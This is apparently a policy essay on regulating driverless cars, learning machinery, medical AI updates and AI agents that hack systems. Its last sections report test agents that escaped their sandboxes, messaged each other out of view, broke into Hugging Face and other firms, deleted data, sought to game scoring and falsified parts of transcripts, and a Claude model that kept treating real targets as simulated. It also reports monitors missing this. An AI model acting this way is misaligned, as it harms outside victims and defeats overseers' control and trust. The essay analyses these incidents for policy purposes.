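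A better objection is that a robotaxi on its way to collect someone has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the federal reports of all operators and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In the crashes serious enough to compare, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cases and 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure was 44% when the robotaxi had a passenger, so empty seats explain about two-fifths of the gap. Empty seats do prevent injuries, but that isn't evidence of better driving, so the 68% figure is a better guide to driving skill than the 82% one.

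### Too few miles to count deaths

None of this settles whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate at around 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At the middle of that range, Waymo's 271 million miles would produce about 3.4 deaths. A fleet with that death rate would have one death or none about one time in seven by chance. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes motorways and country roads.

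Waymo therefore pools deaths with serious injuries. It has had about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. With a difference that large, it would be surprising if deaths didn't fall too, but the data don't yet show this directly.

Even one death can be hard to interpret. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* found one fatality in the federal reports on Waymo from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where an oncoming driver hit him and drove off. The death counts in Waymo's record, though by this account the software did little or nothing to cause it.

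### School buses, roadworks and fires

A good average safety record can hide repeated failures in particular situations. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses, which human drivers must do while children get on and off. The company recalled about 3,000 vehicles over this in December 2025, but the Austin school district reported more violations after the software update.

In another recall, Waymo called back thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Stillman in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. Federal data showed no Waymo incident at freeway roadworks in Phoenix, one of the cities where it suspended the service, so anyone there who watched only the crash reports would have had no warning.

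Emergency scenes worried NHTSA the most. In its 8 July letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews. Cars had driven into active scenes, blocked ambulances and fire crews, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the excuse that such scenes are edge cases. Zoox then recalled all 105 of its vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke, and received its commercial exemption the same month.

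The letter has no legal force of its own. According to another law firm's briefing on Mondaq (2026), the letter names no company, sets no standard, and contains only a request that developers bring their solutions to a meeting. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would require operators to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and clear their cars from a closed area within two minutes of a notice. It would also give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how the vehicles behave around emergency crews.

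These failures don't cancel out the crash record. A self-driving car can crash less often than human drivers and still block an ambulance, and any harm to the patient from the delay won't appear in crash reports. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in the Infobae article that companies' safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down traffic jams and unusual failures.

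### Can results replace inspection?

Waymo's record is good evidence for regulating outcomes. IIHS could find that Waymo's cars crashed less without understanding the company's neural networks. For common kinds of crash, a regulator with honest reports and mileage figures could compare companies without examining their models.

Such evidence takes time to build up, however. Suppose a new company runs 100 robotaxis for 40,000 miles each in a year. At the IIHS human rate, those 4 million miles would produce about 16 reportable crashes, so if the company had only 5, a regulator could be fairly confident that it was doing better than human drivers. But at Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, the same mileage would produce less than one crash with a serious injury. The company would have to go three and a half years without one before its record was good evidence that it did better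 on serious injuries too, and by then it would have replaced its software many times.

The results also have to be true. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had given federal investigators a false report about the crash in which its car dragged the pedestrian. Even honest wording can mislead. Jang used a language model to classify the companies' written accounts of crashes. Other data showed that the driverless car had hit someone else in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way, apparently because of how the companies had framed their accounts.

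IIHS president David Harkey says the present data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, and IIHS researchers say their method of reading every report by hand is unsustainable. Requiring every operator to report its driverless miles would be an obvious fix and would cost little. Without that requirement, outsiders can't calculate how often Zoox's or Tesla's robotaxis crash.

Waymo says that its crash comparison looks backwards, and that it decides whether a new software release is safe enough by using a safety case, a reasoned argument that the software is safe. Britain and the UN draft would have outsiders check that kind of argument, while US federal law leaves it to the company. The practical alternative to counting crashes is therefore for an official or independent auditor to review the company's reasons for thinking that the car will stop for a school bus, and then test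 the car with a bus. Neither step requires an official to read the millions of numbers inside a model.

Use-based rules have some advantages for self-driving vehicles that they lack elsewhere. The use is known in advance, miles are easy to count, and human drivers provide a benchmark. Even so, the regulator has ended up asking how competent the software is, because rules on pedals and mirrors couldn't cover that.

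### The cost of waiting

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road also hurts people. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains that people expect these cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record.

Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or 200 million a year at that pace. If its comparison with human drivers is right, and people would drive all those miles instead, a year's ban would lead to roughly 620 more crashes with an injury and 40 more with a serious injury or death. The true numbers are probably lower, since nobody would drive the empty miles between passengers and some riders would take a bus, but even half as many crashes would be serious harm.

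The estimate applies only to Waymo, and the federal rules on pedals haven't kept Waymo off the road. The rules did delay Zoox, but nobody outside the company can work out its crash rate, so it's impossible to say whether the delay led to more deaths or fewer. Resistance from big cities probably reduces Waymo's mileage more than the federal rules do. Infobae reports that officials there are worried about traffic disruption and lost driving jobs, which are separate concerns from safety.

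Regulators also have options between a ban and doing nothing. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and according to the district, Waymo refused. Such a restriction would protect children from a known fault until the company fixed it. It would also take robotaxis off the road at rush hour, when many of their passengers might drive themselves instead.

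## Robots, machinery and medical devices that change after approval

Robots and medical devices get software updates, like robotaxis, but the law regulates them mainly through a check before sale. The EU calls this check *conformity assessment*, the process of showing that a product meets the safety requirements that apply to it.

For most machines, the manufacturer does the check itself, writes up the evidence and puts the CE mark on the product. For some dangerous kinds, it must use a *notified body*, an independent testing organisation approved by a government. Either way, somebody examines one version of the product, and everyone else relies on it continuing to behave as it did in the test. This is reasonable for a metal press, because the guard that keeps fingers out works the same way from one day to the next, and engineers know roughly how fast it wears.

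### What counts as a change

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Both laws require a machine to be safe when it goes on sale. Under the new law, a business that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after that takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the modified machine again.

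A change counts only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it and it makes the machine more dangerous. The added danger must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Bolting a longer arm onto a robot could well meet this test.

A manufacturer's own monthly software update usually won't require new approval, because the manufacturer planned it, yet it can change what a robot does far more than a longer arm would. An engineer who edits an ordinary program knows which lines changed and can focus testing on them. Retraining can change every weight in a model, so an update meant to improve a robot's grip on wet boxes might also affect how it reacts to a person in a reflective vest. Even if the model never changes, the robot will encounter situations that nobody tested.

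Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, calls the regulation a necessary update, and it directly addresses machines that learn. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the way the machine is meant to evolve. A self-evolving machine may not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. Records of its safety-related decisions must be kept for a year, and the log of safety-software versions for five years. These records would help an investigator work out which version was running when somebody got hurt, but they don't replace testing each version.

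### A humanoid in a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse in Leipzig buys a humanoid robot in March 2027 to move crates. The robot runs on a general-purpose model, and its maker sends an update every month.

A notified body must examine the robot if its machine-learning system has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensures a safety function. Manufacturers of some other risky machines, such as circular saws, can avoid outside assessment by following official standards in full, but the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, lists no such option for this category.

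The maker can probably assess the humanoid without a notified body if a laser scanner and a conventional controller stop it whenever someone comes close, and the model only plans how to lift crates. If the model detects people and controls when the robot stops, the maker needs a notified body. This gives makers a reason to keep learned models out of safety functions, which is probably also good engineering.

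This separation is harder for two-legged robots. Under the regulation, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command, and neither its moving parts nor anything it holds may fall. An arm bolted to the floor can lock its joints, but a humanoid that loses power may topple over with whatever it is carrying, so it has to crouch or kneel before shutting off. The software that keeps it balanced is then part of how it stops safely, and if that software is learned, the maker may need a notified body's assessment after all.

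Nobody has settled what "self-evolving" means. If it covers only models that keep learning after sale, a maker could escape the rule by freezing the weights between updates. Intertek (2025) argues that training itself counts as evolution, so the rule would cover most machine-learning components in safety roles. Intertek sells testing and would gain from that reading, but it has a point, because freezing a model doesn't make it easier to predict.

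The Commission's guide to the regulation could resolve this. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported on 11 November 2026 that chapters on cybersecurity, seats, vibration and overhead power lines were out, but the drafters of the Commission's guide hadn't yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

If a notified body is involved, it examines only the embedded learning system, not the whole humanoid, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). Its type-examination certificate lasts at most five years. During that time, the maker must report changes that may affect compliance and get them approved, so a maker that retrains its person detector every month could need a new approval each time.

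### What the Digital Omnibus moved

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including some AI inside products, on matters such as training data, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. They mostly don't apply directly to AI in products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft. The EU is supposed to add comparable requirements to the law on each of those products.

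In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Leipzig robot's maker is therefore exempt from most of the AI Act's high-risk rules, but the Commission must add matching rules to the Machinery Regulation, including rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

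The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready:

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Unchanged |
| AI Act rules for listed uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act rules for AI in Section A products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
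| AI-specific rules for machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

The December 2027 date could apply to the same robot. If the warehouse uses the robot's cameras to rate the people working beside it, the warehouse is monitoring employees, which is one of the listed uses. Moving machinery to Section B doesn't exempt that use.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or automation, with no bearing on safety, no longer qualifies. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* gives vibration analysis as an example of routine industrial AI that benefits from the change.

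The humanoid's software for planning battery-saving routes would no longer be covered, but its person detector would be. The balance software is harder to classify. Its maker could describe it as mere automation, but the Omnibus still covers any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, and a falling humanoid could break someone's leg.

An AI safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs outside assessment for health or safety reasons. If the balance software doesn't count as a safety function under the Machinery Regulation, and nothing else in the robot requires a notified body, the AI-specific rules due in 2028 may never apply to it. The general machinery requirements would still apply.

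### Double regulation, or a gap?

Manufacturers complained that two laws would cover the same risk. The IoT M2M Council says a connected robotic arm would have needed one assessment for physical safety under the Machinery Regulation and another for its software under the AI Act. HumanXAI (2026) quotes the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promising chief executives that he would try to exempt industrial AI "where possible". Perlo and colleagues, who are researchers rather than manufacturers, also found the overlap confusing.

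The AI Act already included its requirements in the ordinary product assessment, so the claim about two assessments is exaggerated. Under the guidance for notified bodies, a machinery body could check both sets of requirements without becoming a full AI Act body. The burden came instead from having two sets of requirements and standards, many of them unfinished, and moving machinery to Section B doesn't finish them. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to assess risks in the meantime using current technical standards, and to keep up with the state of science to limit their liability.

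Medical-device companies did not get the exemption that machinery makers got, and they are asking why, since their products are already heavily regulated. The line between machinery and medical devices is awkward to draw in a surgical robot. Sidley's *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption* (2026) suggests that AI for moving the arm or limiting its force might count as machinery, while AI that recognises tissue would more likely belong to the medical device. Medical-device companies may still get some relief, because the Omnibus requires the Commission to identify, by August 2027, AI Act duties that it can relax where a product's own law protects people equally well.

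Critics worry more about the delay. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Omnibus Deal Creates Industrial Safety Gap* argues that high-risk AI in products will go unsupervised for another 12 months. "Unsupervised" is too strong for machinery, because the regulation's rules on hazards, task limits and logs begin in January 2027. But for a little over 18 months after that, the humanoid's maker will have no AI-specific duties covering the quality of its training data or the reporting of serious incidents.

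The move to Section B made the machinery rules depend on a text that the Commission hasn't adopted and that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The AI Act's rules for medical devices are already law, but they also don't apply until August 2028, so the move didn't cause the delay for machinery. KAN, a German body that represents workplace-safety interests in standard-setting, says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment arrived at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

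The Omnibus has another loophole for medical devices and other Section A products. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a design before August 2028, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company might then hold back an improvement to avoid the paperwork.

### Robots that leave the factory

Perlo and colleagues compared US, EU and British rules in 2025 and found that the law covered robots best where their surroundings were predictable, as they are for cars, which mostly stay on roads. Future robots might move between homes, shops and schools, and no certification process exists for that. The consumer-safety laboratories that now test locks and materials aren't equipped to evaluate a robot's reasoning.

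Perlo and colleagues hoped to extend a review programme proposed by the US vehicle regulator to other robots, but couldn't say which agency would run it. The proposal has since been withdrawn. Britain's law on automated vehicles makes a company responsible for the driving, but there is no similar body of law to build on for robots that care for old people at home.

The EU has the broadest rules of the three, but they also have gaps. The Machinery Regulation excludes many household appliances, so a humanoid sold to fold laundry might face different rules from the same robot in a warehouse. Perlo and colleagues also ask what it means to be able to "correct" a machine at all times, which could mean a person stepping in as the robot moves or the maker sending a new model the following week. Their complaint that the EU's two laws contradict each other on keeping records is weaker. One law requires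 keeping them for a year and the other for at least six months, so a maker that keeps everything for a year satisfies both.

They found few tests of how safely such robots behave, and no laws requiring such tests. They want governments to make robots pass safety evaluations before public use, and to require documents that explain how each model was trained.

Standards bodies have started to address the mechanical side of robot safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has long had standards for industrial and service robots, and in 2025 it was drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively. Such a standard could specify how a humanoid should stop without falling on anyone, but it is of little use for judging whether the robot has understood an instruction.

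China has taken a more centralised approach. Its industry ministry set up a standards committee for humanoids and embodied AI in late 2025, with robot makers among the members. In February 2026 the committee published a framework for the standards it intends to write, ranging from components to safety and ethics. The framework is mostly a list of planned work, and common standards for parts also help the industry grow, so its publication isn't evidence that Chinese humanoids are safer.

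### Approving the updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried to combine government approval with rapid patching, as Schneier wanted. Normally a manufacturer must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA approves a defined range of changes along with the original device, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new application.

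Congress authorized predetermined change control plans for medical devices in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on the plans for AI-enabled devices two years later. A plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan allows the company to retrain the model on images from new scanners. Each new version must pass a test on 1,000 scans that the model has never seen, 500 of which show a stroke. It has to find at least 90% of the strokes overall and at least 85% on each make of scanner, with false alarms on no more than 10% of the scans without a stroke.

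The original version found 455 of the 500 strokes, or 91%. The second version found 470, but on one make of scanner it found only 78 out of 100, so the company can't release it. After more training, a third version found 465 overall and 91 out of 100 on that make of scanner, and its false alarms stayed under the limit. The company can release this version to hospitals at once. If it later wants the software to find tumours, it has to apply again.

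The test for each make of scanner matters most here, because the second version beat the original on average but failed one group of patients. The plan also has to require new scans for each test, because if the company reused the same 1,000, it would gradually tune its model to them. The company evaluates its own model, so the FDA depends on honest records.

### Could robots have such a plan?

For the Leipzig robot, a plan could allow updates that improve its grip on listed types of crate, up to a fixed weight and on a level floor. The laser scanner, speed limit and stopping system would stay the same. Each new version would have to pass lifting trials, including some with people walking past. This seems workable, and much better than repeating the whole assessment every month or trusting each update.

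Showing that the robots are still safe gets much harder if the updates change the safety function itself. A common engineering benchmark is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, the maker would need about three million hours without a failure. A hundred robots running day and night would take almost three and a half years to reach that total, far longer than the month before the next update.

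The maker of the stroke software can test an update on 1,000 stored scans in an afternoon. Old recordings aren't enough to test a robot, because its movements change what it sees next, and a simulation may miss problems that occur on a real floor. A plan for robots would therefore probably have to keep the updated model separate from the functions that prevent the robot from hurting people. This is hardest for a humanoid, which has to keep its balance to stop safely.

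A general-purpose robot also has no fixed intended use. If customers can ask it to do anything, nobody can list the permitted changes or decide what to test. Regulators could approve one task at a time, so a robot might be approved to carry crates but not to climb ladders. The robot would lose some of its appeal, but the EU's phrase "defined task and movement space" already seems to require something like this.

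The robot's maker may not control the updates either. If the maker rents its model from another company, that company might retrain the model to write better code and, in doing so, change how the robot lifts boxes. The maker would need a contract that lets it keep the old version until the new one passes. The AI Act requires suppliers and makers of high-risk systems to agree in writing on information and technical access, but that duty isn't among those the Commission must copy into the Machinery Regulation. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models still require some documentation.

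EU law already gives robot makers part of the freedom that an American change plan would, because a change the manufacturer planned isn't a "substantial modification". But where no notified body is involved, the maker doesn't need outside approval for its plan. Under the FDA's version, the company must commit to limits and pass marks before it knows how the next model will perform.

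## AI agents that break into computers, and the systems those computers run

A robot's maker can keep the robot's stopping system separate from a model that changes every month, but it can't do this for machines that belong to someone else. An AI agent that breaks into a waterworks can operate pumps that other people bought and certified, and the agent's developer may not know the waterworks exists.

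### From a screen to a pump

Waterworks, power grids and factories run on *industrial control systems*, computers that read sensors and operate actuators. In a drinking water tank, for example, a sensor sends the water level to a controller, which starts a pump when the level is low and stops it when the tank is full. An operator watches the level on a screen and can change these settings. The controller usually can't distinguish the operator's commands from those of an intruder using the operator's screen, so an intruder can make the tank overflow without any part malfunctioning.

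Engineers designed many industrial control systems for closed sites, and companies later connected them to office networks so that staff could monitor them remotely. To do serious damage, an intruder who gains access also has to understand the plant, and even then a relief valve or a safety system that works independently of the network may prevent it.

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored the supply within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The outage would probably have lasted longer if the grid had been more automated and fewer people had known how to run it manually.

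As of early December 2026, no attack run by AI is publicly known to have caused major physical damage. At least one intruder has tried to use AI against a control system. The industrial-security company Dragos described an intruder who used Claude, Anthropic's model, against the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico, around the start of 2026. Claude identified a route towards the utility's control systems, but the attempt to get in failed.

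In tests that Britain's AI Security Institute published in March 2026, the best models completed on average fewer than two of the seven steps in a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Much stronger models have come out since, so that result is probably out of date.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented break-ins by AI agents started as tests. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden "flag", and was supposed to work alone and without the internet.

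Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another inside a service that OpenAI used to distribute software, and then found a way onto the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored. The agents could already produce the flags by cheating, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring program would check how they got them. OpenAI's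 version didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Fortune (2026) reported that they had also entered the systems of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and that OpenAI counted four compromised accounts on four outside services. From 13 to 19 July they returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

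More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing quickly joined in. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", and a few agents refused to take part.

Wijk and his colleagues, who work for the evaluation group METR and for Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They depended on OpenAI for transcripts, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They didn't check OpenAI's separate report.

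### Four tests of Claude

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. It announced them on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

In all four cases, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, was misconfigured and left the connection open. The four cases involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

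| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software to a public library, where 15 systems installed it, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept calling its surroundings a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
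| Unreleased research model | Broke into unrelated outside accounts | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but now thinks the models were also at fault, because they read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were willing to do harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the target was real, it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it carried on in most replays. In a simulated version, newer models did severe harm in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

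CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

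As far as is known, the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents harmed only data, accounts and software. But the Opus 4.7 case shows how a test could reach a physical system. If the fictional target had been a water company with the same name as a real one, the same mistake could have led the model to a real waterworks.

### A harmful act that nobody chose

These cases are hard to cover with use-based rules. The intended use was a safety test, which most lawmakers would want to encourage. The victims were outsiders, and no deployer chose the harmful act or could have prevented it. A law that listed hiring, lending and medical advice as risky uses wouldn't have applied to any of them.

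Supporters of use-based rules could reply that testing an agent's hacking ability is a use, and that a law could regulate it much as governments regulate laboratories that handle dangerous germs. This reply works fairly well for the Claude incidents but less well for OpenAI, whose agents first exchanged messages and reached the internet in May, during training. A rule for hacking tests might not have applied until two months later.

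Extending the rule to all training of capable agents would fix that. But the law would then have to define which agents are capable enough to be covered, which would make it largely a rule about models.

### Which duty would have helped?

A duty to test securely would have helped most in Anthropic's cases. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, and an inspector could have checked the connection before testing began. OpenAI's case is harder because the company had tested its isolation, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI might have complied with a law that only required a tested barrier.

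Monitoring is a more promising requirement there. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it improved its monitoring after studying the attack, so that estimate may benefit from hindsight. Anthropic found that one type of monitor it has since developed would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

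The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so limits on internal use would cover it, while rules that begin when a company sells a product would not. OpenAI found that its usual ChatGPT instructions and software made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same tests. Requiring such safeguards on every test would make it harder to find out what a model can do without them, which is often the point of the test. A narrower rule could let a company switch them off only if the run is monitored live and someone on duty can stop it.

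OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for itself. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

Incident reporting might have helped even earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what the outage meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed. A duty to report might have forced somebody to connect these events, though a report's usefulness depends on how well its writer understands what happened. The records can also be wrong, since Wijk and his colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team examined, though only on a small scale.

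Reports also help other companies find their own incidents. Anthropic found its first three within nine days of OpenAI's disclosure, while the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models and interview staff. The Decoder notes that narrower first investigations could make basic facts public sooner.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security alert. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar argues that decades-old security basics still decide the outcome. He works for Sophos, which sells security, but the case partly supports him, because the agents began with login credentials that were exposed on the internet. But they also used previously unknown flaws, which Hugging Face couldn't have patched in advance. About a day after first getting into its servers,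 they had administrator-level access across several clusters.

### California and Congress respond

The legal responses so far put the burden on different people:

| Response | Who bears it | Main demand | Would it cover the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's lawsuit | OpenAI | Safer testing and monitoring, and surrender of profits | Yes, if the court agrees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers | The ability to shut models down, and incident reports | Arguable |
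| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors | Control of agents on their own networks | Only in part |
| Existing infrastructure rules | Utilities and similar operators | Secure networks and incident reports | No, since no utility was attacked |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under old, broad laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's testing was a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with the public's safety, and that the company's safety promises were deceptive. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he counts it as one of 80 known incidents.

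OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support that claim, but they also make it harder to argue that such break-ins are unforeseeable, at least from now on.

Bonta argues in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure at risk. His claim is about future danger, since nobody has alleged that the agents touched a power station. Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) describes the monitoring and secure testing the state wants, along with penalties of $2,500 per violation. If Bonta wins, a judge will in effect set a rule in advance for one company.

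The AI Kill Switch Act would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. It would require these companies to be able to cut off users or shut a system down, and to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime, and ignoring an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

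OpenAI could already stop its agents in July, and began doing so the day its security alert went off. Until then, it hadn't known there was anything to stop. So the reporting duty matters more here than the kill switch, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the attack happened during a structured test. The government could reply that the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left it.

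The events in May might be a better fit, because they happened in training. If OpenAI had recognised them as a loss of control, a report would have been due by about mid-June, almost a month before the attack.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) calls the bill a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. That complaint seems wrong, because the draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in the article, raises the better objection that companies might meet only the government's minimum when they would otherwise compete on safety. He also doubts that officials could use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He is probably right about that, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted days and even the AI's own developer noticed late.

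The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House announced in September, mostly concerns the networks where agents operate. Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) says the US standards institute, NIST, would write guidance on how organisations can list the agents on their systems, verify who built them and cut off their access. Only federal agencies and contractors would have to follow it. The bill's supporters include network-security companies that might sell the necessary tools.

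A list of approved agents would not have stopped OpenAI's from breaking into Hugging Face, because an intruder can bypass registration. The guidance on detecting agents that exceed their limits might have been more useful to OpenAI, since the incident began on its network.

Neither bill has become law. AP reported on 4 December that Congress still had not agreed on which AI proposals to adopt, or on whether federal rules should override state rules. A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would regulate large developers more broadly.

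### What utilities already have to do

If an agent breaks into a waterworks, the rules on the waterworks itself have the most direct effect. In the United States, rules for such systems vary by industry. Electricity companies that run the main grid must meet cybersecurity standards and can be fined more than $1 million a day if they don't. Pipeline operators have been under federal security orders since a ransomware attack led to the shutdown of the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021.

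Water systems are subject to weaker rules. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, every five years. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to routine inspections, but several states and water associations sued, and it withdrew the plan the same year. Congress passed a law in 2022 under which operators of critical infrastructure are to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the responsible agency missed its 2025 deadline for the detailed rule.

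The EU covers energy, transport, drinking water, hospitals and other sectors in one law, the NIS2 Directive. Medium-sized and large operators must manage their cyber risks. They must also send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For the most important operators, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for writing the directive into national law.

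Duties on operators have the large advantage of helping against a criminal, a foreign army or a stray AI agent without the law having to define any of them. The drawback is that the potential victims pay for them, and a town waterworks with a handful of staff would struggle to defend itself against hundreds of agents working through the night. Some equipment also can't be replaced for years. These duties can limit the damage from an attack, but they give a developer no reason to contain its agents.

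### Whether ordinary law is enough

A sceptic could again argue that existing law is enough, since breaking into computers is already a crime and a careless company can already be sued. Thierer says that, by most accounts, the Hugging Face attack involved a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it". On that view, the company that directed the system should answer for the result.

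OpenAI has come under pressure through existing law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states pressing the company for answers. Alabama then issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI also paused some training and tightened its security without any new law.

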